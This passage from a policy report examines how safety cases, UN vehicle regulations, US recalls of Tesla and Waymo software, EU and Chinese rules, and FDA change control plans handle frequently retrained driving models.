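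The published material mostly covers frameworks and methods. Uber's self-driving unit released its framework in 2019, and Waymo published its method in 2023. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* describes a general framework from which the company builds a separate safety case for each use. When a person supervises the truck, the case includes claims about hiring and training that person. For driverless trips, Aurora replaces those claims with others about driving without help. The framework shows which claims change with the use, but new weights for the same route would affect evidence deeper in the argument. UL 4600 does not require companies to publish that evidence.

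### No pass mark

According to UL, the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass or fail criteria for safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines "safe" as an acceptable level of risk "as defined by the safety case", so the people who write the case also decide how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could both conform to the standard even if their vehicles had very different crash rates.

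Koopman replies that developers are free to choose their technology but must follow the rules when they explain why it is safe. Someone who thinks 1 in 10,000 is too lax for the braking example can at least find the number, see what depends on it and object. But this helps only people who can read the safety case, and the public usually can't. Legislators can add a minimum level of safety. A US bill on driverless trucks, for example, would require a safety case to show that the trucks are at least as safe as conventional ones.

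### Choosing the assessor

UL 4600 allows the independent assessor to be an employee of the developer, though Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. An employee knows the product well and can review a new version quickly, which is useful when releases are frequent, but may find it hard to delay a launch. The developer can keep the result of the assessment private.

Some developers have hired outside reviewers. Waymo (2025) had the German testing company TÜV SÜD spend several months auditing its remote assistance and how it manages its safety case. The auditors used an industry guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2 instead of UL 4600, and examined the company's processes more than the safety of any one software version. Gatik (2025) also reported a TÜV SÜD review of its approach.

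In 2026, Edge Case, which helped develop UL 4600, spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case against that standard and others. It examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of the claims, which Edge Case chose. Aurora paid for the review, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Edge Case says he has no say in which projects it takes on or what its reports contain. Even a fully independent review of this length could not be repeated for releases that come every four weeks, so most updates would depend on the developer's own checks between audits.

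### A case written to fit the decision

A more general criticism is that a safety case can become paperwork that confirms a decision already made. The people who write it start with the claim that the product is safe and then look for support, often with a launch date approaching. In its 2025 report, Aurora announced that commercial launch was near while it was still finishing the driverless safety case for its first route. This shows the pressure on the people writing the case, but not that the conclusion was fixed, since companies have to plan launches in advance. Frequent retraining makes this worse, because the easiest update is to change the version number and leave the argument as it was.

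Developers can reduce this risk by producing evidence as they work. The truck developer Torc says its automated software tests generate much of the evidence for its safety case, so it doesn't need a separate safety phase before launch. This makes outdated results less likely, though it does not stop engineers from choosing tests that the model will pass.

SPIs are Koopman's stronger reply, because results from the road can contradict a claim after its authors have stopped questioning it. But the developer also chooses the SPIs and their thresholds. Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work at Volkswagen companies, add that a claim can be false even if its SPI stays within the threshold, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. They suggest that engineers argue against their own claims and use a second set of indicators to check the SPIs themselves. One would record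 every serious loss without an earlier breach of a lower-level SPI. In the braking example, if a car hit a stationary car while the count of missed frames was still normal, the collision would show that the maker had been measuring the wrong thing.

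## Software updates to vehicles: approval under UN rules, recall in the United States

Under UL 4600, a developer's own staff check most updates between audits. Vehicle law also leaves much of the judgement to the maker, but it adds duties that a voluntary standard cannot impose. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations require the maker to hold a certificate for its update procedures and to consult an authority about some updates. In the United States, the maker can release an update without seeking approval, but must issue a recall if the update proves dangerous.

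### A certificate for the update process

The main rules are in *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, where governments agree on common vehicle rules. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) phased the rules into EU type approval. They have applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers send updates that affect approved characteristics, since July 2024 to every new vehicle of that kind, and since July 2026 to new complete vehicles in general.

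The maker needs a software update management system, a set of documented procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It can check the system again at any time and withdraw the certificate. Without a certificate, the maker cannot apply for approval of a new vehicle type, but its existing approvals stay valid even if the certificate expires.

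The full text from the UN (2021) defines software to include data as well as instructions, so new weights for a trained model count as an update.

The regulation also defines an identification number for approval-relevant software, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so the software behind an approval under Regulation 171 has an R171SWIN. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port, and the maker keeps a register of the software versions it covers, along with data, such as checksums, that reveal tampering. The number has to change only if a modification leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. Fifty successive versions of the software could therefore share one number, because it identifies the approval rather than the exact software.

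Before each update, the maker must assess whether it affects an approved system, adds or alters a function, or makes the old test results inapplicable. The maker records its answers and whether it sought approval, and confirms that the update passed its own verification and validation. If the installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not protect the driver from a new model that installs correctly but drives worse than the old one.

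### A retrained lane-change model

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Suppose a manufacturer has approval for one that keeps the car in its lane and, when the driver confirms, changes lanes on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The system sometimes detects motorcycles late, so the manufacturer retrains its camera model on more recordings of them and changes nothing else.

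For the original approval, the maker gave the authority a table of the system's features, with the speeds, road types and other conditions in which each one works. The maker also described the system's limits and how the car checks that the driver is paying attention. The authority audited the safety documentation, and the system was tested on a track and on public roads. The maker now has to decide how much of this the new model affects.

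| Question | Answer for the retrained model |
|---|---|
| Could the update affect an approved system? | Yes: driver assistance, and emergency braking too if it uses the same camera model |
| Does it add or alter a listed function? | No |
| Do entries in the approval documents change? | No: the speeds, roads and conditions are the same |
| Do the old test results still cover the car? | Uncertain, because the test car ran the old weights |
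| Does the system still meet the requirements? | Yes, if the maker's own tests are reliable |

If the maker decides that the new version of the model does not affect the approval, it files its records, keeps the same R171SWIN and releases it. Nobody outside the company has to examine the new version before release. The authority sees the maker's procedures at the audit and can ask for the records later.

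If the maker decides that a modification changes the approved vehicle type, it must notify the authority. If the modification is unlikely to cause harm, the authority can treat it as a "revision" and reissue the changed pages of the documents. If the authority wants more inspections or tests, it treats the modification as an "extension", as under the EU's type-approval law. It might, for example, repeat a lane change with a motorcycle approaching from behind. The authority can also decide that the car needs a new approval.

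The regulation does not make clear which route a retrained model should take. Two cars belong to the same type if they do not differ in essential aspects such as the "system characteristics and design" of the assistance system. Under a strict reading, makers could have to submit every retrained model to the authority, since new weights can change how the system behaves. A maker could equally argue that the design is unchanged because the sensors, functions and network structure are the same.

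### Same functions, different behaviour

Most of the maker's questions concern what the system is supposed to do, which retraining usually doesn't change. A retrained model might detect motorcycles earlier but start missing lorries parked at an angle, and every entry in the feature table would still be correct. The maker can find such a regression only through the questions about test results and requirements, which it cannot answer without testing the new model. It therefore needs much of the new evidence before it can decide whether it has to involve the authority.

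The wording of Regulation 171 adds to the difficulty. Some requirements say the system "shall" do something, others that it "shall aim to" or "shall be designed to" do it. For example, a system that makes turns must be designed to respond to relevant traffic lights. UNECE explains that assessors can verify "shall be designed to" requirements more easily by examining the design, such as the control strategies, than by measuring performance. A trained model may have no separate control strategy to examine, and its design documents can stay the same after retraining even if it starts to miss more red lights.

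Drivers may also learn little about the change. Regulation 156 requires the maker to be able to tell them how an update affects the vehicle's functions. But the maker could truthfully tell a driver that an update adds no functions, even if the new version needs help in different situations from those the driver has learned to expect over several months.

After release, the maker must notify the authority of any crash it learns of in which safety equipment such as an airbag deployed or someone needed medical attention, if the assistance system was on or had been on in the previous five seconds. It also reports at least once a year, with separate figures for before and after any "significant changes" relevant to the data. A maker that considers retraining insignificant could combine the results of several trained models, which would make a decline after one update hard to see.

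The rules on updates are also changing. In November 2025 the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations adopted a new series of amendments to Regulation 156 with 42 of 43 votes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a collection of working documents. An action plan from the same month, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, still listed the effect of updates on existing approvals as a matter to consider. Germany has also reported enforcement problems in a case where one authority certified the maker's update system and another approved the vehicle. It wants a single authority to do both, but the UK has submitted comments warning of large consequences for makers that work with several authorities.

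One proposal would reduce what authorities learn. If a car does not store its RXSWIN, the maker currently has to declare the software versions and renew the declaration at every change, so the authority at least knows that a new model exists. A later working document, also in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, suggests removing the renewal requirement, on the grounds that makers will declare versions under the individual regulations instead.

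### Release first, recall later

NHTSA, the American regulator, relies on crash reports, investigations of suspected defects, and recalls.

A standing order from 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation. When a car behaves dangerously without crashing, there may be no report under this order, and the agency then depends on complaints, journalists and the company.

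A maker that finds a safety defect must file a recall, though a remote update can be the whole repair. According to NHTSA, as quoted by InsideEVs, the maker must still file a recall notice when a remote update reduces an unreasonable safety risk. The notice makes the defect, its cause and the repair public, often after the cars already have the new software.

### Tesla's weekend update

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version to drivers in an early-access programme for its driver-assistance system. By the next morning, customers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking for no reason.

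The first version of Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the fault to two computer chips that could lose contact with each other when the car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks that process video on one of the chips then ran less consistently and sometimes produced wrong speeds for nearby vehicles, so the car braked when no collision was imminent. Tesla does not attribute the fault to retraining. The update disrupted the neural networks by affecting another part of the system, a risk the International Transport Forum warns about with conventional updates.

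Within hours of the first reports, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On cars that had, it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, restored an earlier version, or both. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla decided on a recall the next day. When it filed its first recall report on 29 October, all but 17 of 11,704 cars had the correction.

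In an amended report in December, Tesla raised the number of affected cars to 11,728 and reported that all of them had the correction by 12 November. It had received 39 customer reports, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries. The correction seems to have worked. Tesla's testers could no longer produce the fault, and none of the reports it had received by 27 October was dated later than the 25th. However, the emergency measure temporarily left some drivers without a safety feature that might have prevented a collision.

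Tesla found this fault quickly because the car sounded a chime, showed a warning and braked, which the driver could hardly miss. Another Tesla feature, the "rolling stop", let cars pass some stop signs without stopping completely. Tesla introduced it in October 2020 and decided to recall it fifteen months later, in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on that feature. The feature worked as Tesla had intended, so monitoring for faults would not have found a problem.

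### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while the signals were still showing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a regression caused by the interaction of two functions. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and should move. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, but the new predictions made it unsafe.

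| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The new release is in broad use |
| 22 September | Monitoring records the first known incident |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

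Waymo took eight weeks from the first known incident to get the fix into every car. Its monitoring caught that incident, but the company connected it with the defect only after its engineers looked into why such events were becoming more frequent. No collision resulted, though Waymo knew of 12 related police citations. Media reports prompted the federal investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A regulator that does not approve updates may also have to ask whether a repair exists. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, later had to email Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall.

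Incidents continued after the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining two more from January 2026, one involving a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to judge whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

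That majority does not show how much the fix reduced the rate of incidents. The cars drove for about eight weeks between the first known incident and the completed fix, and for nearly a year between the fix and the new inquiry. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. If 86% did, it would hardly have changed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public cannot calculate the true figure because the total count is hidden. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March. The inquiry also has to establish the causes of the later incidents, which might include a different weakness. The remedy was incomplete at best, since cars continued to pass stopped buses after receiving it.

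### Restricting where the cars drive

An operator can often keep its cars away from a hazard sooner than it can correct their software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of such floods. It did this by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work.

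Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so no recent update introduced this weakness. The company decided on the recall four days after the incident, but it was still working on the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA reminded it that it still had to describe that remedy. The restriction protects passengers only if forecasts and maps identify the flood in time, but it reduces the pressure on engineers to release the permanent correction early.

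Waymo used the same approach after its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving first, decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, according to Waymo. Five months later, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways. Regulators cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Within days, Waymo filed another recall, with no remedy ready, for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The June update did not solve the wider problem of closed roads, though it may still have worked as its engineers intended, because the new recall concerns what Waymo calls unusual circumstances.

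### Speed of repair and who bears the risk

The American system allows very fast repairs because the maker needs no permission for a correction. Tesla replaced its faulty version in less than two days. Under the UN rules, a maker can be just as quick if it decides that the correction does not affect the approval. If the correction needs an extension of the approval, the maker has to wait, and the modification clause in Regulation 171 sets no deadline for the authority's answer. Going back to the previous version avoids much of this delay because that version is already approved, but it brings back any faults the update was meant to remove.

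The authority's checks might have missed both of these bad updates, which weakens the case for waiting for approval. Tesla's fault appeared only when the car came out of a low-power mode, and a track test could easily start with the car fully powered up. Waymo's cars responded wrongly to school buses only in some encounters. The authority would also have become involved only if the maker had recognised that the update could affect an approved function. (Driverless cars need approval under a different regulation, UN Regulation 185.) Neither fault would have counted as an occurrence that must be notified afterwards under Regulation 171, because nobody was hurt and no airbag deployed.

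Recall records are not enough to determine whether the UN or US system is safer. They include only the faults that somebody noticed and omit the number of updates the same companies released without trouble, so they cannot be used to calculate how often updates go wrong. Europe has no comparable public record of the updates that manufacturers judged harmless under Regulation 156. The United States may appear to have more bad updates partly because it publishes them. The companies also supply the chronologies in the recall reports and decide when an incident becomes "known".

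In both systems, the public bears much of the risk of a bad update until somebody detects the fault. Tesla's early-access customers chose to try new software, but the drivers behind them did not, and neither did the children getting off a school bus in Austin. American law makes the company pay for the repair, which gives it a reason to test carefully, but it pays only after the public has been exposed to the fault. An approval authority can prevent some of that exposure by examining an update before release, but drivers then keep the old version and its known faults for longer. Drivers using driver assistance also remain responsible for noticing when a retrained model behaves differently than it did last week.

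A maker can limit how many people are exposed to a faulty update by releasing it in stages. Tesla's faulty version went to fewer than 12,000 cars because only early-access drivers received it. Waymo spread its school bus fix over 12 days, which gave it time to stop if the new software malfunctioned but left some cars with the old fault for longer. Regulation 156 requires the maker to identify which vehicles will receive an update, but allows it to update them all at once.

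## UN Regulation 185: approving driverless vehicles by safety case

Under UN Regulation 171, a driver watches the road and can brake if a retrained model makes a mistake. A self-driving car has no such driver, so an authority needs better evidence about the software before approving the car. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations adopted two matching sets of rules for such vehicles, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both require a safety case that the maker writes and an outside body examines.

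The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain, the conditions they are designed for. They cover Level 3, where a person must still take over when asked, and above.

### Two treaties

The World Forum needed two texts because its members work under two treaties, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The EU, Japan, South Korea and others apply regulations under a 1958 agreement, approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. UN Regulation 185 falls under this agreement and binds the countries that apply it. A second agreement, from 1998, also includes the United States, China and Canada. A global technical regulation under that agreement is a template that each country can choose whether to write into its own law.

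UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, the text will be considered adopted six months after that notice and will enter into force the same day. No authority can therefore grant an approval under it before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, about a month after the June vote.

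Global Technical Regulation 26 needed only the vote. Each country is then supposed to start incorporating some or all of it, or explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA, the American regulator, has so far taken a softer approach. On 31 July it opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance would not require American manufacturers to show anyone their safety cases.

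### From audit to service

The two texts rely more on a company's processes, its safety case and in-use monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Suppose a maker wants approval for a robotaxi to carry passengers around one city at up to 50 km/h.

The authority first audits the maker's safety management system, which is the company's processes for finding, controlling and monitoring risks over the product's life. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, auditors check that the safety policy covers governance, risks throughout the life cycle and ways to involve staff in a safety culture. The people who make safety decisions must also have suitable qualifications and experience. If the maker retrains its model, this audit covers the team and rules that will produce every later version.

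The maker then submits the safety case, in which it must argue that the robotaxi can handle normal traffic, critical situations such as a child running into the road, and failures of its own equipment. The authority checks whether the maker's scenario analysis covers the reasonably foreseeable conditions.

Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A maker can repeat thousands of dangerous situations in simulation, but the results are useful only if the simulation is realistic enough, so the rules require the maker to show that its test tools are credible. The maker could, for example, stage the same emergency stop on a track and in the simulator and compare the results. Retraining can weaken this evidence as well. The old pedestrian detector may have reacted to simulated and real pedestrians in the same way, while the new one responds to some detail found only in the simulated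 images.

The authority can check the maker's results itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists confirmatory testing as part of the assessment. These tests can reveal wrong or selective results, but a few days of track testing cannot establish how often a robotaxi will kill someone.

After approval, the maker must continuously monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. Each vehicle also carries a data recorder for automated driving. The European Commission wants the next version of the rules to include leading indicators. In research it presented in October 2026, it tested two candidates on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before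 a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash has a more dangerous gap than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

These scores are useful, but they come from human driving, and crashes are so rare that even a good indicator will raise many false alarms. The indicators also depend on what the car detects, so if the model misses a pedestrian, the car may not record a time-to-collision value.

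### A competent and careful driver

A driverless vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft guidance treats this as a general concept instead of a number. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must explain how they define and apply the concept, taking account of national differences, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. Manufacturers can compare the vehicle with a reference driver, judge its behaviour directly, or combine the two.

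For a frequently retrained model, the choice of approach greatly affects how much work is needed. Suppose the maker uses crash statistics and decides that competent and careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as American drivers in general. Each new version would then need to drive about 550 million miles without a death under the zero-failure formula, twice RAND's figure.

A reference driver is much easier to use repeatedly. Suppose this driver takes one second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second each second. From 50 km/h, the driver stops in about 28 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the robotaxi must avoid the collision too. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the reference driver would also hit them, so a collision alone would not show that the robotaxi is worse. The maker can run every new version through a large catalogue of such scenarios.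 But the catalogue contains only situations somebody thought of, whereas crash statistics also include those nobody anticipated.

Two makers could meet the requirement with quite different levels of safety, as they could under UL 4600. Under Regulation 185, however, an authority can reject a benchmark it finds too lenient. Authorities in different countries may judge the same benchmark differently, and because countries recognise each other's approvals, the more lenient authority's decision could apply in the stricter one's country.

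### Updates after approval

For driverless vehicles, as for the lane-change system under Regulation 171, the difficult part is deciding how large a change must be before the authority has to examine it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists "system updates and thresholds" among the planned topics for the working group's second phase, so the question of which updates a maker can release without approval is still under discussion.

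Regulators can base a threshold on the safety case because it links each claim to its evidence. One rule could be to involve the authority only when a claim changes, for instance when the permitted speed rises from 50 to 60 km/h. That would keep the number of applications low, but it would let through a new model that meets every written claim yet performs worse at something the claims don't cover. Requiring an application for every new set of weights would avoid this, but a maker that releases a version every four weeks would have to file 13 applications a year for each vehicle type.

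A threshold based on measured results would fall between these. The authority could, for example, require a new assessment if the retrained detector misses more pedestrians than before in any listed condition. The maker and the authority would have to agree on the conditions and tests in advance, and someone would have to keep the test cases secret from the team that trains the model.

Any threshold works only if there is a release to assess. A robotaxi that learned online, gradually adjusting its braking to local traffic, could drift away from the approved behaviour without any single change large enough to reach a threshold. The simplest solution is to keep the parameters fixed in the vehicle and use the data it collects to train the next numbered version. Neither the earlier list of topics nor the later one in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond* mentions online learning.

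### The EU's rules of 2022

The EU already had a similar scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking without a driver. Like the UN regulation, it relies on a safety management system, the manufacturer's documents, traffic scenarios and reports from vehicles in use.

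The EU uses a different benchmark, defining unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Some human drivers are tired, drunk or distracted, so a driverless car could meet this benchmark and still be less safe than a competent and careful driver.

The 2022 rules identify the approved software by a number that the maker defines, much like the RXSWIN under Regulation 156. They define a vehicle type in almost the same words as Regulation 171, so it is equally unclear whether new weights count as a new design.

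Until 2026 the EU also limited exposure by letting makers register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, under its small-series scheme. A cap like this reduces the harm a bad update can do but slows the collection of evidence. If each vehicle drove roughly 50,000 miles a year, as Waymo's cars do, a fleet of 1,500 would need more than three and a half years to drive RAND's 275 million miles.

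In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* took the first step towards lifting the limit, starting with automated parking. Its requirements are much more specific than those for robotaxis. A parking car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. In one test, the assessor places the smallest object the system must detect in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve on a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

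A maker could repeat tests like these on every retrained version, because a car park is small and its traffic is slow. The rules also require a process for assessing planned changes to the car park, such as a new layout. City streets have far more combinations of events, and a short list of tests would leave most of them out.

### China's mandatory standard

China published its own standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to cars, buses and trucks at Levels 3 and 4, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over when asked, the system must bring the car to a safer state by itself and be able to change lanes to do so.

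| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 | EU rules of 2022 | GB 44721 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Binds countries that apply it | Template for national rules | Binding in the EU | Mandatory in China |
| Automation | Level 3 and above | Level 3 and above | Fully automated, three uses | Levels 3 and 4 |
| Start | End of January 2027 at the earliest | Adopted June 2026 | September 2022 | July 2027 for new types, July 2028 for all |

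China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the national rules drew on the draft global regulation but added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Detailed provisions make a retrained system easier to assess, because an assessor can check whether the new version still changes lanes and stops when nobody takes over, and two assessors should reach the same answer. A maker that only has to match a careful driver can argue about what that driver would have done. But detailed provisions are more likely to need rewriting when the technology changes, and makers must follow the old wording of a mandatory standard until it is rewritten.

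The two Chinese dates also limit how long older designs are exempt from the new rules. From July 2028, the standard applies to every vehicle type, including those launched before it existed.

### A second phase that runs to 2029

FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the UN rules as a beginning. Its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the true test would be experience on the road and that the rules should change as evidence accumulates.

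The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Votes and a six-month objection period follow. Regulation 185 takes about a year to go from the working party's approval in January 2026 to its earliest possible start date. On the same timetable, the last amendments would apply from early 2030. By then, a maker that releases a model every four weeks would have shipped about 47 versions since the June 2026 vote.

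The World Forum can adopt guidance faster than it can amend the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), it may adopt the first guidance document in March 2027, less than a year after the rules it explains. Authorities could have guidance on how to treat retrained models well before the regulation covers them. Some countries wanted the guidance early, while others feared that changing the schedule would disrupt their national consultations.

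Several proposals for the second phase are relevant to updates. The Commission wants monitoring results to lead explicitly to corrective action and a review of the approval, and wants makers to have a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. The UK has found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching provision on how to assess them, so each authority has to invent its own check.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper also considers approving the driving system separately from the vehicle. If ten car models used the same supplier's system, an authority could assess a retrained version once instead of ten times. But the supplier might withhold information from the carmakers, and legal responsibility could be unclear when the system and the vehicle work badly together.

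### The Dutch proposal: audit the company's AI work

A separate UN working group is studying AI in vehicles. By April 2026 it had listed 23 risks, including poisoned training data and tests that cover too little. The UK proposed adding organisational risks, such as poor management of changes and safety processes that deteriorate over time, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

At the group's October meeting, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system". Companies would need documented processes for data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, in addition to their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The proposal draws on standards including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management in any industry. The aim is to avoid special tests for AI products and new approvals for model updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

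The main argument for the proposal is speed. If each approval took three months, a maker with a four-week cycle would have three newer versions ready by the time the approval arrived, and passengers would ride with faults that the maker had already corrected. Companies also retrain repeatedly, so it makes sense to examine how they do it. Because the proposal names no type of model, it would not need rewriting when a new architecture appears.

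However, an audit of procedures may never examine the results of individual versions, and a bad release like the one behind Waymo's school bus recall could go out under a valid certificate. A fourth management system could also duplicate much of the other three, and it would have the same split between authorities that Germany reported under Regulation 156.

Authorities may not be ready for such audits either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Sweden has pointed out that authorities still need clarity on how to assess the use of AI, and the working group's reference document is not due until June 2027.

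The Dutch idea is most convincing for routine retraining within limits that the approval already sets. If a new version met a measured target in each important condition, the maker could release it without waiting and send the authority the results. Without such targets, the authority would be trusting the maker to notice when a new version performs worse.

### The Japanese proposal: examine end-to-end systems

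Japan's proposal, from the same month, concerns end-to-end systems, in which one model does all the driving. Japan acknowledges their advantages, such as flexible responses to traffic and lower costs because the car depends less on detailed maps. But it worries that nobody can easily see how the model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. It suggests identifying the issues, then discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then drafting amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

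If a single network handles both seeing and planning, there may be no boundary between the two, so engineers could not confine the effects of retraining to one component. Training it on extra night-time images could change how it recognises pedestrians and how closely it follows lorries, and the maker would have to test both. Salay and colleagues advised against such end-to-end systems in 2017 for much the same reason.

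One objection to stricter rules for end-to-end driving systems is that rules for one architecture tend to become outdated. Regulation 185 mostly avoids such rules by concentrating on how safely the car drives. Regulators would also have to define "end-to-end". A maker could train one network for the whole task but have it report the pedestrians it detects along the way, or add a conventional emergency brake that can override it. Some of these designs would be easier to assess than others, and a single label would not distinguish them. Stricter rules could also push makers towards a design that is easier to document but drives less safely.

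Japan has not proposed any actual requirements yet, so the drawback of its plan is mostly the time it takes. The Dutch and Japanese ideas conflict only if regulators conclude that end-to-end systems need technical rules, because the Dutch plan is meant to make such rules unnecessary. Regulators could avoid much of the conflict by setting requirements for evidence. For example, they could require every maker to keep each released version and the sensor recordings from any serious crash, so that investigators can run the same model on the same data. This requirement would apply to both a single network and a system with separate parts, without having to define either.

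## Medical devices: approving future changes in advance

UN working groups are still discussing which driverless-car updates a maker may release without an authority's approval. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its device application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application.

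### Locked algorithms

Device rules have traditionally assumed a "locked" algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input (Solaiman, 2025, *From Bench to Bedside*). A maker can still retrain a locked model, but the new version may need its own review.

Most machine-learning devices reach the American market through a 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). New kinds of devices with low or moderate risk go through De Novo classification instead, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. After a 510(k) clearance, the maker must apply again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but only has to document smaller changes.

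Applying for approval of each change is slow. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the median 510(k) review of such devices took 151 days in 2024. A developer releasing an update every four weeks would make five releases in that time. The median De Novo review took 372 days. Frequent changes are common outside AI too. By the end of 2024, manufacturers had filed 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices with premarket approval, or about 32 per device, according to figures in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025).

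### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them a legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on food, drugs and devices. Under that section, a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA can set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify the agency or users if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The section covers all devices, with or without AI.

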